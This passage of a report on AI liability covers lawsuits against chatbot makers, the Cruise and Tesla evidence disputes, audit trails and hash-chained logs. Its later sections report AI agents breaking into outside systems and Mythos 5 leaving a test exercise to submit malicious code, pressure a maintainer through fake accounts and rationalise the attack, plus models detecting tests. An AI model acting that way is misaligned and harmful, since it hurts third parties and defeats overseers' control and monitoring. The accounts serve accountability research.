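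The settlement came 23 months after the death, and the parties kept its terms private. The secrecy weakened deterrence more than the delay did. Other developers learned that such a claim can survive in court, but not what it costs to lose or settle one. A two-year delay reduces a penalty's weight by only 36%, even for a company that discounts future costs at 25% a year.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. The company said in its filings that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's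 Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

The bankruptcy still shows how little a plaintiff may be able to collect. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that one bidder had offered just over $32 million for the app and its models, and that Disney would pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of its intellectual property. These sums together barely exceed the minimum figure for the company's debts. The company wants to sell its assets free of "all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as the law allows (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). If the court agrees at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December, the new owner could keep running the app without owing anything to most of the people it had already harmed.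 Anyone with an unsettled claim would have to share the proceeds with the other creditors, or pursue Google or the founders instead.

### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, sued OpenAI that August, 15 months after GPT-4o launched. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in California in November. Many of these cases are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which lets one judge deal with the questions they share. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed further suits in October 2026 and expects them to join the proceeding. One of these suits concerns a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who killed himself after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT.

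Lawsuits now allege a wider range of harms. One couple says ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the epilepsy medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman in North Carolina plan to murder her husband (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

The largest group of cases comes from the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died and 27 were wounded. Months earlier, OpenAI had noticed the future shooter's violent conversations with ChatGPT. Its leaders debated whether to warn the police and decided not to. The company closed her account, but she opened another. Families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison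 Dupré, 2026). In June, OpenAI had faced just over 20 consumer harm and wrongful death suits in total.

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, with penalties that could total billions of dollars (Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

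| Case | Conduct and harm | Filing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Use from April 2023, death in February 2024 | October 2024 | Settlement in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Model launch in May 2024, death in April 2025 | August 2025 | No reported verdict or settlement |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Decision not to warn police in 2025, shooting in February 2026 | April and September 2026 | No reported verdict or settlement |
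| Florida v. OpenAI | Conduct over several years | June 2026 | No reported verdict or settlement |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Conduct over several years | October 2026 | No reported verdict or settlement |

No jury appears to have decided any of these cases. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o carefully enough, nearly 31 months after the company launched it.

Social media litigation is a rough guide to how long the state cases could take. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to children, and 34 months later, in August 2026, the company agreed to major changes to how minors can use its platforms (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). On the same schedule, OpenAI would settle with the eight states in August 2029. But the Meta case also shows that a group of states can win changes to a product as well as money,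 which a single family can seldom do.

### What the companies changed

The table below sets the main changes beside the lawsuits and other pressures that came shortly before them.

| Change | Date | Lawsuits | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces suicide-prevention messages and stricter settings for minors | October 2024 | Garcia, on the same day | Press coverage of the death |
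| OpenAI launches parental controls | September 2025 | Raine, in August | Press coverage, a Senate hearing and an FTC inquiry |
| OpenAI retrains ChatGPT to handle users in crisis | October 2025 | Raine | A new California law, and work already under way |
| Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s | October 2025 | Three more families, in September | The FTC inquiry, the California law and a Senate bill |
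| OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | January 2026 | Seven suits in November | The California law takes effect |
| OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | The same seven suits | Newer models, and few remaining users |
| OpenAI relaxes its criteria for alerting police | February 2026 | None yet over Tumbler Ridge | A press report and demands from Canadian ministers |

ChatGPT's parental controls are the best evidence that a lawsuit can change what an AI company does. ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years without them when the Raines sued. OpenAI promised the controls that day and launched them 34 days later. The company may have feared bad publicity more than damages, but the publicity depended on the lawsuit, because the complaint quoted Adam's conversations at length. The suit very likely brought the controls forward, even if OpenAI would have added them eventually.

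The same episode is evidence against general deterrence. Garcia had sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the judge let the case proceed in May 2025. OpenAI's lawyers must have known about both events, and parental controls are a common precaution. Yet OpenAI offered none until 11 months after the Garcia suit, by which time a family had sued OpenAI itself. The company may have thought a general assistant was safer than an app built for relationships with invented characters. If so, the suit against Character.AI did not lead it to check that belief carefully enough.

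Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors was a bigger sacrifice, since it took the main product away from a whole group of users. Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) notes that minors could still make videos of characters. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors altogether. California's new law, which stops short of such a ban, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users and lets people sue over violations. Garcia had campaigned for the law, so her suit may have influenced the company partly by helping to produce it. Someone who only compared dates would credit that influence to the legislature alone.

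Some of OpenAI's changes had begun before anyone sued. Three weeks before the Raine suit, OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long conversations and said it was working on ways to recognise distressed users. The evidence that lawsuits led to the end of GPT-4o is even weaker. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT in early August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because they complained. When it withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The pending suits may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to complaints a second time, but there is no public evidence that they did.

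After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI agreed to change its practice on police referrals before the lawsuits were filed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the company's internal debate about the shooter's account within two weeks of the attack. Canadian ministers summoned the company, and before the end of February it had told them it would refer more cases to the police. The families sued in April. OpenAI must have expected them to, so fear of liability could have played a part, but the government's demand for answers is enough to explain the change.

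### Why the dates cannot settle the question

A death can lead to a lawsuit, a newspaper investigation, a Senate hearing and a bill within weeks of one another. If the company then changes its product, a before-and-after comparison measures only their combined effect. The study of damages caps in five states used other states as a comparison group. Researchers have no such group for chatbot companies, because there are only a few large developers and all of them follow the same news.

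Meta is the closest comparison, because it made similar changes when no family had sued it over a chatbot death. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Two weeks later Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers. Press coverage and angry senators may therefore be enough to produce changes like OpenAI's. But Meta also had its own reasons to fear liability, since it was already fighting thousands of suits over social media and made its announcement three days after the Raines sued OpenAI.

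Deterrence can also work before anyone sues. A company may fix a fault after receiving a lawyer's letter, or cancel a risky feature on its own lawyers' advice. If nobody is then harmed, researchers have no death, lawsuit or announcement to count. Public cases therefore come disproportionately from situations where deterrence failed, which makes liability look weaker than it is.

Most of the changes are also precautions rather than measured improvements in safety. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, but it used its own tests. Nobody has published a reliable enough count of suicides or violent acts involving chatbots to show whether such cases became rarer. Parental controls help only if parents know their child uses ChatGPT and turn the controls on.

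The best evidence of the companies' motives would be their records from the weeks when they decided on the changes. If someone wrote in an email that a feature had to be ready before a court hearing, that would reveal more than dates alone. Trials might make such records public, but Garcia settled before her trial.

### The FTC's subpoenas and the suit to halt development

An investigation can begin long before a lawsuit would reach a verdict. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The FTC started an inquiry that summer, and by mid-October it had confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly covered safeguards and privacy policies as well as safety incidents (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*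 that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

Based on Nagin's work on certainty, this kind of pressure should matter because it arrives within months and does not depend on a verdict. The eventual penalty may be modest, since the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company also broke a specific rule. But it can obtain an order governing the company's later conduct, often for 20 years, and seek large fines if the company breaks it, so the threat is greatest after the first case. Neither company has publicly attributed a change in its testing to the subpoenas, and it is too early to expect much evidence either way.

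On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The groups base their case on California's law against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

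Unlike Garcia or the Raines, these plaintiffs want a court to stop a danger before it does its worst damage. Stopping it early would avoid the problem of a company too poor to pay for a catastrophe, but a judge would have to do a regulator's work without a regulator's staff. A judge may well decide that the legislature should settle the question. Until a court takes the request seriously, the suit probably adds little to what the companies expect to lose.

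### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The most complete investigation of an AI company so far concerned a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

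Cruise's staff met regulators the day after the accident. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging by then. The staff at the meetings played a video of the accident but did not mention the dragging, and in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. The law firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive them.

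California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. The department said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Within days, Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. By the end of the year, its chief executive had resigned, nine other senior people had lost their jobs, and the company had cut about a quarter of its staff.

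The fines came later and were small. Cruise paid California's utilities regulator $112,500 and the federal road safety agency $1.5 million, both for failing to disclose information. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxis the following month.

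All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told officials, not for running over the pedestrian or for the software's mistake. They give other companies a strong reason to report accidents fully, provided that the companies are required to report them and officials can check the reports. Officials could check Cruise's account against the car's video, but an AI developer that summarises a private test for officials may be the only party that has the results.

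Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. The permit requirement was regulation in advance, and it let an official act within three weeks without proving negligence to a jury. Florida's attorney general, by contrast, has to ask a judge for something similar against OpenAI. Investigation after the fact therefore worked in Cruise's case, but mostly because the company needed official permission to operate.

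The penalties' deterrent effect is harder to judge. When General Motors closed Cruise, it also blamed the cost of expanding the business and growing competition, so even that closure was not purely a punishment.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Companies that merely use AI face smaller but more frequent claims. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay.

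Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in February 2024, 15 months after the conversation. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Reporters could not find the chatbot on the site the week of the ruling, but the airline had not said when or why it removed the chatbot.

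The case set a clear rule that deployers are responsible for their chatbots' mistakes, but the award is too small to deter anyone. Suppose a chatbot misleads 10,000 customers, costing each C$650, and 20 of them bring a claim and win C$812 each. The company pays about C$16,000 for C$6.5 million of harm. Most of the deterrence must come from embarrassment, but the case got huge news coverage because it was the first of its kind, and similar rulings will eventually stop making the news.

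Group claims could make the threat of a lawsuit more serious. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday for discrimination over its software, which helps employers screen candidates. In May 2025 a federal judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join his age claim, which could include a very large number of people. That ruling came 27 months after he sued and did not decide whether the software had discriminated. The case also concerns Workday more than the employers that used its software, so an employer might reasonably expect someone else to pay any damages.

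### Signs of the opposite effect

OpenAI's response to the chatbot suits partly resembled defensive medicine. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. He said OpenAI would now relax the restrictions, arguing that new safety tools made this possible. The planned change also shows how quickly pressure from customers can work against pressure from plaintiffs.

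Plaintiffs have begun using companies' candid statements against them. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested its autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. The nonprofits' suit relies on executives' public warnings. This gives other companies a reason to admit less.

In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, OpenAI's own monitoring gives the plaintiffs their best evidence, because staff had seen and discussed the danger. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts accept that defence but punish OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge, developers would face less legal risk if they monitored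 less. A court could prevent this by holding that a company with hundreds of millions of users should look for conversations that suggest a user is dangerous.

There is some evidence that developers are disclosing less about their models, but little that lawsuits are the reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on this disclosure, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The index had changed its criteria and added new companies, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Competition is a strong motive for secrecy, and many of the items the index scores, such as training data, have nothing to do with chatbot deaths. Copyright suits over training data are a more likely legal cause than suits over those deaths.

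While facing lawsuits, OpenAI has also disclosed facts that plaintiffs could use against it. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Fear of litigation has not stopped the company from publishing such findings, but outsiders can't tell what it chose not to study.

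### Whether any frontier release has slowed

There is no public evidence that a lawsuit has delayed a frontier model. OpenAI launched GPT-5 less than three weeks before the Raines sued the company, and followed it with GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. In September, Florida asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models. On 1 October, the company began rolling out Dots, a new system of autonomous agents.

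Companies have held back some products. OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults from December 2025, postponed the feature, and by March 2026 had shelved it indefinitely, according to the Financial Times. Liability was probably one consideration, because suits over teenagers' emotional attachment to chatbots were pending. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a frontier model, to selected organisations. The company cited security, because the model was so good at finding security flaws, and no lawsuit over Mythos had prompted the decision.

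The pattern makes financial sense. Parental controls cost OpenAI little, and erotic chat was an optional extra, but new frontier models keep customers and investors from moving to a rival. If 50 harm suits each cost OpenAI $20 million, which is a high guess, the total would be $1 billion, or 0.2% of the $500 billion at which investors valued the company in October 2025. If a few months' delay would cost more than that, these suits give OpenAI a reason to make a model safer for teenagers but not to release it later. A court order to stop or a penalty in the billions could change that, but so far no AI developer has publicly faced either over a frontier model's safety.

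## What records an investigator would need

If one of the suits against OpenAI reaches a jury, the family's lawyers will have to prove what happened, which system did it and that the harm resulted from it. To show negligence, they will also need evidence of who made the important decisions, what those people knew and what else they could have done. The evidence for these points comes from different records, often held by different parties.

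| Question | Records that answer it | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Inputs, outputs and actions, with times | Deployer or developer, sometimes the user |
| Which system did it? | Model version, instructions and safeguards in force, and a saved copy of the model | Developer and deployer |
| Who decided? | Release approvals, exceptions to normal rules, and the name of whoever acted on an output | Developer and deployer |
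| What did they know? | Safety tests, internal objections, earlier complaints and incident reports | Mostly the developer |
| What else could they have done? | Precautions considered and rejected, with their expected cost and benefit | Mostly the developer |
| Did the harm follow? | What people or machines did after the output, and outside evidence such as medical or bank records | Victim, deployer and third parties |

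A plaintiff who has to prove negligence depends heavily on the developer's files. From the start, the Raine family could quote Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, but those conversations do not show what OpenAI's leaders had been told before they launched GPT-4o.

Records of rejected precautions matter because following common practice is not always a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company might have a memo estimating that a new safeguard would delay a launch by two weeks and prevent most of a known type of harm. A jury could use that memo to weigh the delay against the harm. If there is no such record, the plaintiff has to pay an expert to guess at the figures, and the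 company will dispute them.

### Development and training records

A useful record of a safety test includes the exact version of the model, what the testers tried and what they found. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a good result from April may not hold for the version customers get in May. The original test plan is also worth keeping. OpenAI's testers fitted GPT-4o's safety evaluations into a week, and an investigator could not tell from the results alone what a longer schedule would have covered.

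*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of each release decision that shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, what they said and who decided. The record would also show whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision, and someone would later add what happened. The paper proposes the same kind of record for earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, because the release is only the last of many decisions.

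A company could appear to comply by writing down the objections after it had already decided. The entries therefore need dates that nobody can change without detection, which cryptography can help to provide.

Good records of dissent can also help a careful company. If testers raised 200 concerns and one proved right, the company can show the jury its written answer to that concern and the reasons it gave at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the decision by this record rather than by its outcome. They would also hide the objectors' names from the public, but not from an outside supervisor, so that junior staff could object safely.

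Training records help explain where a model's behaviour came from. They cover the sources of the data, how the company filtered it, the settings of each training run and the versions of the model saved along the way. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that developers record enough to reproduce the training of any model they release. Few investigators could afford to repeat the training of a frontier model, so the saved versions are probably more useful. If one version refuses a dangerous request and the next complies, investigators can focus on what the company changed in between. The engineer in the General Motors case did much the same when he compared an old ignition switch with a newer one.

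### Deployment and interaction records

An investigator needs to know the exact configuration the user had when the harm occurred, because the model's name is not enough to identify the system. A chatbot's answers also depend on the instructions its deployer wrote, the documents and tools it can use, and the filters that check its output. Companies often try a new version on a fraction of their users first, so two people who open the same app at the same time may get different systems.

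Interaction records contain the system's inputs and outputs. For an AI agent, they should include its tool calls, which are requests such as running a program, searching the web or sending a message, and the replies it received. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Users may see only a summary of this reasoning, so an investigator should ask for the original.

Full logs of private conversations are risky to keep because hackers might steal them or staff might misuse them. Ojewale and colleagues favour recording details such as the time and model version, with redacted summaries that point to fuller logs kept under stricter access controls. But in a case about suicide, the lawyers will argue over the exact words. A company that kept only the times of the conversations would protect its users' privacy but also discard the best evidence against itself.

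When a hospital or bank assigns a person to check an AI system's output, its records should show who saw the output, whether they changed it and who had the authority to overrule it. Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft doctors' notes, and its policy makes doctors responsible for every word. If the logs show that doctors accepted 98% of drafts unchanged, usually within five seconds, they did little actual checking. Because the hospital could have seen this in its own logs, it is harder to put all the blame on the doctor who signed the note.

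### Models used only inside a company

Most cases against AI companies so far began when a customer or a bereaved family complained. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no customers to complain, and *Catastrophic Liability* warns that companies may use their most advanced systems this way for long periods, out of regulators' sight. If such a system does harm, the company's own records may be the only way anyone finds out.

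The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI was testing internally. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. One incident took place in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then notified the affected organisation. If it had deleted its test transcripts after six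 months, it would probably never have found the incident.

Internal systems need the same records as public ones, including who authorised a test and what access the model had. There is a case for keeping the internal records longer, because no complaint will prompt anyone to look at them.

### An audit trail for language models

Many companies already have some of these records, but they are spread across test software, configuration files and old emails. Ojewale and colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, designed a way to combine technical events and human decisions in a single chronological record.

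Small pieces of software attached to a company's existing tools add an entry whenever something important happens, such as when a test ends, a new version launches or a chatbot's instructions change. People add three other kinds of entry. An approval authorises a step, such as a launch. A risk waiver allows an exception to a rule for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each of these three lists the person responsible, the reason and the model it applies to.

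The system can add entries but not edit old ones, and it links each entry to the one before so later changes are detectable. An auditor can retrieve all entries about a particular model, compare two versions, or export the relevant entries for a court.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. A customer follows its advice and later learns that the mortgage is unsuitable. With some invented details, the trail might look like this:

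| Date | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Tests end, with unsuitable advice in 6% of answers | Test software |
| 5 March | Waiver allows a launch above the bank's 5% limit, for 30 days | Head of risk |
| 6 March | Version 1.2 goes live for a tenth of customers | Deployment software |
| 20 March | Version 1.2 goes live for everyone | Deployment software |
| 9 April | Version 1.2 advises the customer | Chatbot software |

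The waiver expired on 4 April, so the bank was breaking its own rule when the customer asked for advice. An investigator would need both the technical entries and the waiver to discover this. The entries show only that version 1.2 was working normally, and the waiver does not show that the chatbot was still running in April. A stricter form of the design could require a valid approval before any launch.

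In the second scenario, a health system uses an AI tool to draft summaries of patients' visits, and its safety staff notice that patients with abnormal test results are getting follow-up care late. The audit trail would show which version of the tool and which templates each clinic was using, and whether the delays began after a change. Staff would still have to read patients' charts to see whether the drafts had omitted anything.

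Both scenarios are thought experiments, and no real bank or hospital has tested the design in this work. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program that records training, testing, approvals and use, which shows that the logging is technically feasible. They suggest field experiments to find out whether logging would make companies behave better, which is still unknown. An executive could also approve something by phone and leave no entry in the log.

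### The Tesla crash data

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows that a company can have the crucial record and still fail to produce it. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo. The driver had looked away to pick up a phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

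Tesla's cars save a "snapshot" of what their cameras and software detected before a crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car involved uploaded its snapshot to Tesla almost immediately and then marked its own copy for deletion, which they say is standard practice.

The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its index for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. But the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the computer from the wreck. In October 2024, five and a half years after the crash, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot from a copy of the computer's contents, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in its *Sealed Order on Motion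 for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) that Tesla had possessed the data "all along".

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. A Tesla engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably acted to delete its central copy. The judge was not persuaded that Tesla had withheld or tried to destroy evidence on purpose, but she called its failure negligent and ordered it to pay what the plaintiffs had spent getting and analysing the data. At the trial in the summer of 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million in compensation and punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

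The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said this proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. The jury still had to decide who was to blame, even though the data established what the system had detected.

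Records can also contradict people's memories. A Tesla technician who had helped the police in 2019 stated that he never switched on the Autopilot computer. Switching it on could have put the snapshot at risk. Tesla withdrew his account after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had been sending data during the police inspection.

If the judge was right that Tesla's failure was honest, even a company that means to cooperate has to check that it can find the data it keeps. The case also depended on a second copy of the data that Tesla did not control. A chatbot's user may have a copy of the conversation, but usually only the developer has the model. Even for cars, the second copy may be getting harder to use. The hacker who found the snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash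 today.

Handing over records in an unusable form can be nearly as bad as losing them. In October 2025, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in a fatal crash case. The company had repeatedly failed to produce documents about vehicle testing, then supplied them in a format that made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs" (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*).

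### Reconstructing an incident at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had to investigate its own work in 2026. It had given several models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. One of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real software project, then used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

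UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that nobody was monitoring the exercise as it ran. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and staff noticed it three days later because a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. They stopped the tests within about an hour. Because AISI had saved the transcripts, it could review all 122 runs. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

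The transcripts showed what the model had done. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted it from just before it submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers produced such a summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue while another program imitated the replies it would have got online. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

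With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task, it continued attacking in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued attacking in 3 of 25 trials.

An investigator could use this method to test whether a precaution that nobody took would have helped. AISI acknowledged that it had not told the model to avoid deceiving people or misusing its internet access. The experiment suggests that an explicit ban would probably have prevented most such attacks, but that more information about the maintainer would not have. The evidence is indirect because the researchers put the ban in the summary, while a deployer would normally put it in the model's original instructions.

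This reconstruction needed the full transcript, the model's complete written reasoning and access to the same model. Under an agreement with Anthropic, a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. A bereaved family would probably need a court order to get anything comparable. Even AISI had no details of how Anthropic had trained the model, so it could only hypothesise that the underlying cause was training that favoured completing tasks.

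### Limits of reconstruction

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may behave differently each time it faces the same situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs. An investigator who repeated the exercise once would most likely have seen none. The most serious behaviour came mainly from a single run. If its true frequency is 1 in 43, an investigator would need almost 130 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A few harmless reruns therefore can't clear a company, and the original log is much better evidence than any repeat.

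A model may also behave differently if it recognises the reconstruction as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the incident for this reason. In 89% of runs in a larger set of simulated exercises, the model wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 in those exercises, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

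A model's written reasoning can also mislead an investigator. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was not real. They concluded that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", which means reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. Someone who read only the transcript might have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding.

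Depending on the model, the reasoning contained explicit thoughts about harming real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify either the reasoning or the models' answers, though they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning. This uncertainty is a bigger obstacle to fixing a model than to holding its developer liable, because a negligence case depends mainly on what people at the company knew and did.

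An investigator may also have more records than people can review. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January incident because its search had left out a set of tests with internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 750 working years.

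The wider search found no other incident as serious as the first four, which is reassuring about that danger. But a transcript with no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage, whatever else the model had done in it. Using Claude to review other Claude models' behaviour is also a weakness if they share blind spots. In a lawsuit, the other side should be able to run its own search with different software, so the company has to keep the 98% of transcripts that its first scan filtered out.

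## How records can be made hard to alter or leave out

An AI company usually keeps the records that plaintiffs would use against it, so after a death or a break-in, the people with the most to hide may also be able to edit the log. Cryptography can make such edits easy to detect for a few cents per thousand entries, but it helps much less when an event was never logged.

### Hashes and hash chains

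A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from data. A widely used method, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes, whether the data is one word or a million pages. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. Someone who holds only the hash of a document can therefore check years later whether the version a company hands over is the original.

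In a hash chain, every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are four entries from an imaginary developer's log, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 May: tests find dangerous answers in 4% of trials | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 3 May: a tester objects to the launch | 7c1e | a93b |
| 3 | 4 May: the head of product approves the launch | a93b | 20f6 |
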